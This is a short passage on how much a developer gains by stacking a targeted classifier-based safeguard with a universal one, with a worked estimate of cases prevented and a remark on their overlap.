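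A developer with enough money can use both safeguards. If a classifier finds 80% of high-risk users and there is no evasion, the targeted safeguard alone prevents about 800 cases, and adding the universal one prevents about 440 more, for a total of about 1,240. The total is less than the sum of their separate effects because some people would have been protected by either one.
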